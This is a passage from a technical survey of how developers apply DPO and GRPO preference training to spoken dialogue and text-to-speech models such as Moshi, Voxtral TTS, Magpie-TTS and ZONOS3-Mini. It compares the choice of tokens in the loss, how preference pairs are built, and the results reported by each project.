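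### Pairs from real conversations

Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. Every 80 milliseconds it generates one text token and eight audio codes. The text token is either part of a word Moshi is speaking or padding that keeps the text in step with the audio. The text stream therefore shows both what Moshi says and when it speaks.

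Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, built preference pairs from conversations between Moshi and members of the public. They transcribed each conversation with timestamps and discarded the users' audio for privacy. They then used Mistral Large 2, a text model, to look for replies that were unhelpful, unsafe, wrong, badly timed or otherwise flawed.

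Moshi's flawed reply became the rejected response in each preference pair. For content problems, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply, and a text-to-speech model spoke it in Moshi's voice. If Moshi had interrupted, the chosen reply started after the user finished and kept the original words if they were adequate. If Moshi had stayed silent, the chosen reply was a new answer. The text-to-speech model also recreated the user's speech with its original timing.

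This gave 154,301 pairs with separate contexts. About 57% had only a timing problem, 20% only a content problem, and 23% both. Silence accounted for 82% of the timing-only pairs and interruption for the rest. The final training set had 93,490 pairs, with fewer cases of silence. Of these pairs, 73% had a content problem.

Wu and colleagues found that DPO on text and audio tokens together was unstable and performed poorly. They compared several versions of the loss, dividing log-probabilities by length in each. Question answering is the average accuracy on three spoken tests. Safety is the average on two benchmarks, one of which also checks that the model still answers harmless requests:

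| Tokens in the loss | Question answering (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (before preference training) | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| Text | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| Text and audio, in one margin | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| Text and audio, as separate DPO losses | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| Text, with an ordinary next-token loss on audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Adding audio tokens to the DPO loss left the model slightly worse on both measures than it was before training. Wu and colleagues point out that their preference pairs are based on content and timing, so the chosen reply need not sound better than the rejected one. There are also eight times as many audio codes as text tokens (1,000 and 125 in a ten-second reply), so most of the tokens in the loss carry no reliable preference.

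Training only on text still covers timing, because a late or missing reply changes the padding. The results for different kinds of pairs show how closely timing and content are connected:

| Pairs | Number | Question answering (%) | Safety (%) | Words before a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Moshi interrupted | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
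| Moshi stayed silent | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| All pairs | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final set | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

The silence pairs, which are labelled as a timing problem, improved Moshi's factual answers more than the pairs labelled as a content problem. The chosen side of each silence pair is an answer by a much stronger language model and the rejected side contains no answer, so these pairs also train the model on content. After training on them, Moshi produced over four times as many words before a 1.6-second pause, and a longer answer has more chances to include the right fact. There were also more than twice as many silence pairs as content pairs, which may explain part of the difference. The interruption pairs come closest to isolating timing, and they changed both scores by only about a point.

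Length normalisation contributed to both the gains and the talkativeness. Plain DPO reached only 36.2% on question answering and 24.1 words before a pause. For a reply of 100 text tokens, β = 0.3 with normalisation is equivalent to 0.003 in plain DPO. Moshi did not collapse with such a small β, perhaps because the learning rate for its main network was 5 × 10⁻⁹, two hundred times lower than in the runs where other speech models collapsed. Even so, some experiments peaked after about 30% of the first pass over the data. The automatic scores also missed faults such as noises during silence, so the researchers checked for these by talking to the models.

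### Results over several turns

Wu and colleagues collected four hours of new conversations with each version of Moshi, and annotators rated 99 conversations per version. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the tuned model scored higher on coherence, engagement and relevance. At 90 and 120 seconds it still scored higher on engagement, but they report trade-offs with coherence and relevance. Their preference pairs mostly correct the first bad reply in a conversation, which may explain why the benefit was clearest early on.

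The annotators read transcripts, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the voice sounded. The tuned model ran with an extra setting that adjusts padding, which was chosen after trial conversations. The results therefore reflect both preference training and a manual correction to how much Moshi speaks.

Tuning Moshi with a text-only loss did not worsen its pronunciation. The mismatch between its text and a transcript of its speech fell from 5.70% to 4.89%. When the researchers used the same preference pairs to tune a version of Moshi with a slightly different voice, the mismatch rose from 3.78% to 5.88%, and the number of words before a pause rose from 19.3 to 91.3. Text tokens depend on the audio that precedes them, so a difference in voice can still disturb a model tuned with a text-only loss.

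Two minutes is also short for this kind of model. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played recordings of up to an hour to the original Moshi, and every run ended in gibberish. They traced this to Moshi discarding the first entry in its memory once its four-minute window is full. Keeping that entry prevented the gibberish without any training. Preference pairs from the start of a conversation could not have included this fault, because it appears only after the window fills.

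### Removing audio tokens from the loss

The Step-Audio team at StepFun (2025), in *Step-Audio-AQAA*, reached a similar decision with a different design. Their 130-billion-parameter model answers spoken questions by alternating between ten text tokens and fifteen audio tokens. When the text runs out, only audio tokens follow. DPO on all tokens left some of the speech out of line with the text. The team suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens, and removed those tokens from the loss:

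$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\!\!\sum_{t:\,y_{w,t}\notin A}\!\!\delta_t(y_w)\;-\;\beta\!\!\sum_{t:\,y_{l,t}\notin A}\!\!\delta_t(y_l)\right)\right].$$

Here $A$ is the set of audio tokens and $\delta_t$ is again the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model. The sums exclude all audio tokens, but the model still receives them as context.

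A plausible reason for the misalignment is that the speech in a rejected reply usually matches its text. If the text contains a factual error, DPO on all tokens lowers the probability of both the error and speaking the text correctly. Audio tokens also dominate the sum of log-probabilities, because at about 42 per second, a ten-second reply has over 400 of them and perhaps 40 text tokens. This explanation is an inference, and the team reports no measurements that would test it.

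Because the mask excludes audio tokens from the loss, preference training does not directly target how a reply sounds. Suppose a user asks for a whisper, and two replies contain the same words, one whispered and one shouted. The replies differ almost entirely in their audio tokens, so the masked loss provides almost no signal for preferring the whisper. Training can still change the sound, because text and audio share the same weights, but that change is not guided by preferences about sound.

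Text strongly influences what the speech contains. In the team's experiments before DPO, with GPT-4o judging chat quality, a version that generated only audio tokens scored 1.72, while the version that alternated ten text tokens with fifteen audio tokens scored 4.03. Better text should therefore lead to better spoken answers even if the loss excludes the audio.

*Step-Audio-AQAA* gives no scores with and without the mask, so how much the masked DPO helped is unknown. The final model is a weighted average of three sets of weights, and the DPO version contributes only one part in eleven. The model's human ratings, which were higher than those of two competing systems in most categories, therefore mainly reflect the two supervised versions.

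### The token choices side by side

The three projects differ in what the model generates, so they are not direct tests of one another:

| Project | What the model generates | Tokens in the DPO loss | Little or no direct training on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Align-SLM* | Semantic speech tokens | All | Voice and recording quality |
| Moshi | Parallel text and audio | Text, including padding | Sound |
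| *Step-Audio-AQAA* | Alternating text and audio | Text | Sound |

*WavAlign* ran its main experiments on VITA-Audio, which alternates text and speech tokens. The model generated eight replies to each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the content and sound of each reply from 1 to 5. *WavAlign* averaged the two scores so that the preference label would reflect both content and sound. It then paired the replies with the highest and lowest averages, keeping only pairs whose averages differed by at least 0.5.

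| Training of VITA-Audio | Knowledge and reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Expressive speech (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 94.1 | 2.55 |
| Supervised | 50.7 | 99.2 | 2.59 |
| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 65.0 | 1.22 |
| DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 71.3 | 2.56 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 96.3 | 2.43 |
| GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 96.3 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on text, supervised loss on all tokens | 57.6 | 97.1 | 2.91 |

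DPO on all tokens badly damaged both the answers and the speech. Restricting DPO to text tokens avoided most of the harm but brought little overall benefit, and safety still fell by 23 points. The average for expressive speech did not change, but empathy rose from 4.01 to 4.38 and control of acoustic features such as pace and volume fell from 2.26 to 2.03. DPO on all tokens harmed a second model, Kimi-Audio, but the researchers did not try text-only DPO on it.

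The harm from training on audio tokens depends on the method. GRPO on all tokens caused only a small loss of expressiveness, perhaps because it used fresh samples and a KL penalty. No run applied DPO to the audio tokens alone, so it is unclear whether the damage under DPO comes from those tokens or from training text and audio tokens on one label.

The labels contained little reliable information about sound. Human ratings of replies to the same prompt varied much more for content than for sound (a variance of 1.07 against 0.39). If the two ratings vary independently, content accounts for about 73% of the variance in their average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings also agreed with human rankings much less on sound (a correlation of 0.15) than on content (0.50). Full-token DPO therefore trained hundreds of speech tokens on a label that mostly reflected content.

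The best version in *WavAlign* kept a supervised loss on all tokens and gave GRPO more weight when the samples were good and clearly different. Listeners found its speech more natural than the original model's in 66.2% of comparisons and less natural in 20.0%. But in the Moshi experiments, a next-token loss on audio lowered question-answering scores by almost five points. The two studies used different supervised examples and preference methods, so neither result establishes whether adding a supervised loss helps DPO.

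### Separate pairs for meaning, sound and timing

Masking is unnecessary if each pair differs in only one respect. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used a model that writes its whole reply before speaking it. Its log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\text{reply}\mid x) = \log\pi_\theta(\text{text}\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(\text{speech}\mid x,\text{text}).$$

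In the preference pairs for meaning, the two responses had different texts, which a language model compared, and DPO used only the text part of each response. In the pairs for sound, both responses had the same text, so the text part cancels from the margin and only the speech tokens affect the loss. The flat-voiced response from the opening example could therefore no longer be preferred for its correct answer.

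The dataset has 165,700 pairs, divided among meaning, predicted MOS, intelligibility and emotion. WER here measures how well the speech matches the model's own text, and the emotion rank compares each system with recordings of human replies:

| Pairs | Meaning (0–10) | Predicted MOS | WER (%) | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
| Only those for the quality in each column | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
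| Meaning, predicted MOS and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

DPO on speech tokens can improve scores for sound when the preference label concerns only sound. For meaning, Arora and colleagues found that training on text alone was the most stable and effective choice. Adding speech tokens or a supervised loss on speech did not help.

Separate pairs do not remove every conflict, since training on all four kinds together made the emotion rank worse than it was before training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the judge of meaning gives higher scores to safe, generic replies, which leave less room for emotion. All the scores are automatic, and UTMOS was used both to select the sound pairs and to measure the improvement, so the large rise in predicted MOS needs confirmation from listeners.

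Timing can also have its own training signal. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut long human conversations into short windows around changes of speaker, interruptions and brief responses such as "uh-huh". The model generates several continuations within each window, and the rewards do not depend on the words in them. The reward for starting a turn is highest when the model begins at the same moment as the person in the recording. Other rewards cover brief responses and giving way when interrupted.

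Yuxin Li and colleagues chose a form of GRPO over DPO because GRPO learns from every continuation in a group instead of only a pair. The method improved turn-taking while keeping reasoning and instruction following at a comparable level.

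## What developers of released text-to-speech systems report

Companies that release speech models generate far more audio than research tests do, in more languages and from worse recordings, so they run into failures that a few hundred test sentences can miss. Their reports are good evidence that a failure happens but weaker evidence of its cause, because developers seldom train the same model with and without a single change. They usually introduce preference training together with new data, a new tokeniser or a further round of reinforcement learning. For example, the Step-Audio-AQAA report doesn't compare its masked loss with an unmasked one.

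### Voxtral TTS

Mistral released Voxtral TTS with open weights in March 2026. Its codec encodes each 80-millisecond frame as one semantic token and 36 acoustic tokens. A network built from a 3-billion-parameter text model generates the semantic tokens one at a time, and a small flow-matching network turns random noise into the 36 acoustic values of each frame. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) names Seed-TTS, from 2024, as an early example of this kind of hybrid.

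The hybrid needs two DPO losses. The semantic tokens have ordinary log-probabilities, so *Voxtral TTS* applies the standard loss to them with β = 0.1. The flow-matching network provides no such log-probabilities, and its loss compares prediction errors instead, as ARDM-DPO does for DiTAR. For an utterance of $N$ frames the error is

$$E_\theta(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_\theta(x_i, t_i) - u_i \rVert^2 .$$

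Here $x_i$ is a noisy version of the acoustic values in frame $i$, $t_i$ is the stage of the noising process, $u_i$ is the correct direction between noise and clean values, and $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that direction. Every frame gets its own random $t_i$. The trained model and the reference model receive the same noise and $t_i$, so any difference between their errors comes from their weights. Mistral's team set β to 0.5 for this loss and weighted the two losses equally.

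They also tried dividing the acoustic error by the length of the chosen utterance, which made training unstable. They don't explain why, but the division may loosen the restraint on the model. Ten seconds of speech has 125 frames, so dividing by 125 has the same effect as cutting β from 0.5 to 0.004. The finding applies only to the acoustic loss. Wu and colleagues divided token log-probabilities by length when they tuned Moshi, and the model improved.

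For the preference pairs, a text model generated sentences that continued or answered the transcript of a voice prompt, each time in the style of a randomly chosen persona. The pretrained speech model generated several spoken versions of each text. WER, speaker similarity, volume steadiness, predicted MOS and language-model judges determined which samples were chosen and which were rejected.

The team trained cautiously, using a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a tenth of the rate at which Vu and colleagues' CosyVoice runs collapsed. They also kept the pretraining loss, computed on high-quality speech, alongside the DPO losses. They stopped after one epoch because longer training on synthetic data made the speech more robotic.

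| Language | WER before DPO (%) | WER after DPO (%) | Change in predicted MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.08 | 0.83 | +0.07 |
| French | 5.01 | 3.22 | +0.07 |
| Dutch | 3.10 | 1.99 | +0.04 |
| Italian | 2.18 | 1.32 | +0.07 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.63 | +0.05 |
| Portuguese | 1.17 | 1.02 | +0.06 |
| Arabic | 2.80 | 2.68 | +0.06 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.51 | +0.04 |
| Hindi | 3.39 | 4.99 | +0.13 |

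WER fell in eight of the nine languages, with German and French accounting for two-thirds of the combined reduction. In Hindi, WER rose by almost half, while predicted MOS improved more than in any other language. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ranked samples by DNSMOS, though the Hindi result could be chance, since it is only one language. Mistral's team describe predicted MOS as poorly calibrated across languages and only weakly related to human preference, but they used it to help choose the preference pairs.

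The team also heard fewer skipped and invented words than in the starting model's speech, and less fading in volume during an utterance. Speaker similarity was one of the ranking scores, but it stayed within 0.01 of its starting value.

No run used the pretraining loss without DPO, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on high-quality speech. Listeners preferred Voxtral TTS to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of voice-cloning comparisons, but they never compared it with its earlier version, so the listening tests do not show where the gain came from.

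The one-epoch limit does not hold for every system. *EmpDPO* describes training for 10,000 steps of 32 pairs each on a dataset of 5,171 pairs, or about 62 passes, at a learning rate 250 times Mistral's. Each step also included 64 clips of replayed speech, two for every pair. This replay, or the quality filter on both sides of each pair, may have allowed so many passes.

### Every clean sample against every flawed one

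JoyVoice, which the Chinese retailer JD described in December 2025, takes the opposite approach to picking one best and one worst sample. If $k$ of $n$ samples contain a character error, pairing each clean sample with each flawed one gives

$$k\,(n-k)$$

pairs. Ten samples therefore yield 9 pairs when one is flawed, 16 when two are, and at most 25 when five are. If all ten are clean, or all ten are flawed, they yield none.

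Twenty-five pairs from ten samples contain much less information than 25 pairs from different texts. Each pair's margin is the difference between two of the same ten changes in log-probability, one per sample. Adding a constant to all ten changes doesn't alter any margin, so nine numbers determine all 25 margins. For example, with two clean and two flawed samples, any three of the four margins determine the fourth.

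The reuse also multiplies labelling mistakes. If a recogniser mistranscribes one of ten correct readings, that reading becomes the rejected one in nine pairs. A best-and-worst rule would produce only one wrong pair from the same mistake.

Difficult texts also get more weight. If errors occur independently with probability $p$, ten samples give $90\,p(1-p)$ pairs on average, which is about 4 for a text the model misreads 5% of the time and 22.5 for one it misreads half the time. This may be useful, since the model has more to learn from the harder text. But developers who count pairs will overestimate the variety of the data, and if they hold out random pairs for validation, they will test the model on utterances it has already trained on. Holding out whole texts avoids the second problem.

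*JoyVoice* calls the method acoustic preference optimisation (APO), which is unrelated to APO-zero. It describes APO as working on individual tokens, but the labels apply to whole utterances and the printed loss is ordinary DPO.

JD reported preference-training results only for JoyVoice-Cascade, a two-stage version used as a baseline, because large-scale preference training of the main model was still under way. On the Chinese test, CER fell from 1.13% to 0.73%. JD describes this as a relative cut of 48.4%, but the two scores imply 35%. English WER fell from 1.75% to 1.45%, and CER on a set of hard Chinese sentences fell from 6.07% to 5.56%. Speaker similarity rose by up to 0.01.

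Human recordings have an error rate of 1.26% on the same Chinese test, so the model's was already lower before DPO. When errors are this rare, the measured rate depends heavily on the recogniser, and listeners might not notice the improvement. JD did not run a listening test comparing the model before and after DPO.

### NVIDIA's pipeline for Magpie-TTS

NVIDIA's *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, a guide for developers who train its Magpie-TTS models, gives an offline recipe complete with commands:

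1. Combine texts with voice prompts or written descriptions of a speaking style. The texts should mix ordinary transcripts with tongue twisters, technical terms and complex sentences.
2. Generate six samples for each combination, and compute the CER and speaker similarity of each.
3. Pair the best sample with the worst, and drop the pair if even the best has a CER above 1%.
4. Train the starting model on these pairs with DPO, checking it on held-out pairs every 200 steps.

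Under the 1% CER limit, the chosen sample for a sentence of fewer than 100 characters must have no character errors, because a single wrong character would exceed the limit.

The example settings for Magpie-TTS are β = 0.01, no SFT term, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a maximum of ten epochs, which is close to the published recipe for Koel-TTS. The same β ruined CosyVoice in Vu and colleagues' experiments, but Magpie-TTS has several codes per frame, a learning rate five times lower and pairs made only from its own samples. The example also keeps a small loss that trains attention to follow the text, similar to the one in AlignDPO.

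NVIDIA generally recommends online GRPO over this pipeline because the samples stay current as the model changes, developers don't have to generate and store a dataset first, and the reward can combine several scores. The last reason hardly distinguishes the methods, since the offline pipeline already ranks by two scores. NVIDIA still considers DPO particularly useful for developers who have human judgements or want close control over the pairs.

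The guide contains no test results, though Hussain and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own, imperfectly matched comparison.

NVIDIA's default settings for GRPO leave out the KL penalty, so no term in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. To compensate, NVIDIA's guide uses a learning rate of about 10⁻⁷ and validation every 50 steps. It warns that the reward is noisy enough for large updates to destabilise training.

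### Better scores without happier listeners

LatinX, a university project from São Paulo, is a 210-million-parameter model that generates speech in English and five Romance languages. Unlike Mistral and JD, its developers asked listeners to rate the model both before and after DPO. After filtering the preference pairs, they balanced them by language, duration and the speaker's average pitch.

These are averages over five languages. XTTSv2 serves as a comparison, and listeners rated on a scale from 1 to 5:

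| System | WER (%) | Speaker similarity, automatic | Speaker similarity, listeners | Naturalness, listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTSv2 | 10.65 | 0.55 | 3.24 | 3.45 |
| LatinX before DPO | 14.58 | 0.43 | 3.63 | 3.41 |
| LatinX after DPO | 8.95 | 0.46 | 3.54 | 3.35 |
| (real recordings) | – | – | 4.07 | 3.78 |

DPO cut word errors by more than a third and raised the automatic similarity score, which is what the preference pairs rewarded. Listeners' ratings fell slightly on both questions, but the 95% intervals (about ±0.08) overlap, so the ratings do not establish that DPO made the speech worse. Listeners detected no improvement despite the large drop in word errors.

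The listeners' native languages may explain part of this. Of 306 listeners, 212 were native speakers of English and 67 of Portuguese, so many ratings of French or Italian probably came from people who would not notice a mispronounced word. But naturalness did not improve in English or Portuguese either. English WER fell from 14.10% to 8.30% while naturalness stayed at 3.17, and Portuguese WER fell from 11.13% to 6.37% while naturalness went from 3.35 to 3.31.

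The automatic similarity score also put XTTSv2 well ahead of LatinX, although listeners rated it well behind. *LatinX* presents listeners' preference for its voices as a strength of its training method, but DPO cannot be the source, because the model did at least as well before DPO. The developers suggest adding predicted MOS or a measure of rhythm to the ranking. Voxtral TTS already used predicted MOS, and its Hindi result is a reason not to rely on it.

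### Teaching a model when to stop

Very short inputs are a common source of trouble in voice assistants. Given one or two words, a model may keep generating indefinitely or skip the text altogether. *GEPARD* describes a complication that arises when developers apply DPO to this fault. Its model has no end marker among its tokens. A separate output gives the probability $s_t$ of stopping at frame $t$, so the log-probability of an utterance has to include those decisions:

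$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{32} \log p(y_{t,c}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-s_t) + \log s_T .$$

The first term covers the 32 small codes of each frame, the second covers every decision to continue, and the last covers the decision to stop. If the software cuts off a sample at the maximum length, the last term is absent. A developer who includes only the first term, as most descriptions of DPO for speech would suggest, does not directly train the stopping output.

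Adjusting the stopping threshold afterwards would not help much, because the model put the probability of stopping between 0.0001 and 0.004 on 99.7% of frames before the end, then jumped to 1. In some runaway samples the model did stop, but several seconds late, so the developers attributed the fault to the main network rather than the stopping output. They also used DPO to reproduce the benefit of classifier-free guidance in a single pass, as Hussain and colleagues did with GRPO.

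In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues at Zyphra (2026) used DPO specifically to reduce early stopping and runaway speech. Zyphra released the model for laptops and phones in November 2026. The model generated eleven candidates for each of 5,089 utterances in four languages. A candidate counted as a failure if it contained no speech, hit the length limit, was much longer or shorter than the original recording, or had a high word error rate. They paired each failure with the most similar complete candidate for the same prompt.

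Matching on similarity removes many differences unrelated to the failure, such as pace or noise level. Its drawback is that pairs with similar internal representations cause the most likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues found. Clark and colleagues guarded against this by adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.05. They needed some protection because they averaged log-probabilities over tokens. Ten seconds of their audio has 1,500 codes, so β = 0.1 on the average is equivalent to about 0.00007 under plain DPO. They trained for four epochs and reported no collapse.

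A GRPO stage followed, with a reward based mostly on WER and the same penalty on overlong samples that Cai and colleagues used. Clark and colleagues discarded every prompt whose eight samples earned nearly equal rewards, which left 2,348 of the 5,089 prompts. For more than half the prompts, the model's samples no longer differed enough in reward to be useful for training.

The two stages together lowered the average error rate over 55 test sets from 8.00% to 6.71% when the model received a speaker embedding. Most of the improvement came from everyday recordings, where the error rate fell from 7.52% to 4.81%, while on clean read speech it fell from 8.28% to 7.79%. When the voice prompt was an audio clip, the error rate on everyday recordings fell from 12.57% to 5.48%.

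Clark and colleagues tested only the finished model, so their results don't show how much of this gain came from DPO. They also used the same speaker network to score both the training samples and the test samples, and did the same with the recogniser in every language except English. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to those two scoring models.

### Where preference training stands in 2026

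DPO is still in use, but several recent systems follow it with online training or skip it. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (January 2026) describes three stages after pretraining. The first is DPO on multilingual preference pairs based on human feedback. The second is GSPO, an online method related to GRPO, with rule-based rewards. The third fine-tunes the model on particular voices. The report's description of the DPO stage omits the number of pairs and the value of β.

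This order suits the strengths of the two methods. People can label a fixed set of pairs for qualities that automatic scores miss, and automatic rewards can then supply the many labels that online training needs. However, the second stage may undo the improvements from the first, as the flat speech after GRPO in the Korean experiments suggests.

*Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (March 2026) says that adoption of DPO and similar methods in text-to-speech "remains limited". Fish Audio used a variant of GRPO to reduce invented words, skipping and drift in the voice. The reward combines a recogniser's confidence, predicted sound quality and speaker similarity. The same recogniser and quality model filtered and transcribed the pretraining data. This keeps the two stages consistent, but a fault that neither model can detect would pass through both stages.

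Fish Audio's variant subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which prevents tiny differences in reward from producing large updates. A KL penalty and small trainable add-on matrices limit how far training can shift the model. The report presents a steadily rising reward as a sign that the design works, but this is weak evidence on its own because reward hacking also raises the reward.

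Xiang and colleagues, whose system appeared in July, also did not use DPO. They used GRPO with a reward that covers content, duration, diversity and prosody. The duration part penalises unusually long or short samples, and the diversity part discourages mechanical delivery. All four parts work directly on tokens, so training does not require decoding audio.

Xiang and colleagues exclude extreme samples, such as those with repetitions or no end marker, from the GRPO updates because they destabilise training. Clark and colleagues built their DPO pairs from these same failures. The difference is consistent with how GRPO scales its rewards. If seven samples receive a reward of 1 and one receives 0, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success only 0.38. A runaway sample is also the longest in its group, so it could dominate the update. In DPO, each pair's influence on the update shrinks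 as its margin grows.

They also kept instruction-following and dialect data out of the first phase of GRPO, because the reward did not measure either ability. In a second phase, they added a reward for the correct dialect. Few developers describe such a precaution, though any ability that the reward does not measure can deteriorate.

None of these reports compares DPO followed by online training with online training alone. Their main practical details are as follows:

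| System | Source of samples | Ranking signal | Safeguards | Reported failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral TTS | Fixed pairs of its own samples | WER, speaker similarity, volume, predicted MOS, language-model judges | Pretraining loss, very low learning rate, one epoch | Robotic speech with longer training; instability when dividing the acoustic loss by length; more errors in Hindi |
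| JoyVoice-Cascade | Every clean sample paired with every flawed one | CER | No extra safeguard described | Training of the main model unfinished |
| Magpie-TTS | Best and worst of six samples | CER, speaker similarity | CER limit on the chosen sample, low learning rate, regular validation | Large GRPO updates can destabilise training |
| LatinX | Pairs from five samples | Better on both WER and speaker similarity | Minimum quality, balanced data | No gain in listeners' ratings |
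| ZONOS3-Mini | Each failure paired with a similar complete sample, then online | Completeness, length and WER, then WER and speaker similarity | SFT term, then KL and duration penalties | Early stopping and runaway speech before training |
| Qwen3-TTS | Fixed pairs, then online | Human feedback, then rules | – | – |
| Fish Audio S2 | Online | Recogniser confidence, predicted quality, speaker similarity | KL penalty, small add-on matrices | Skipping, invented words and voice drift before training |
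| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | Online | Content, duration, diversity, prosody | KL penalty, exclusion of extreme samples | Instability from extreme samples |
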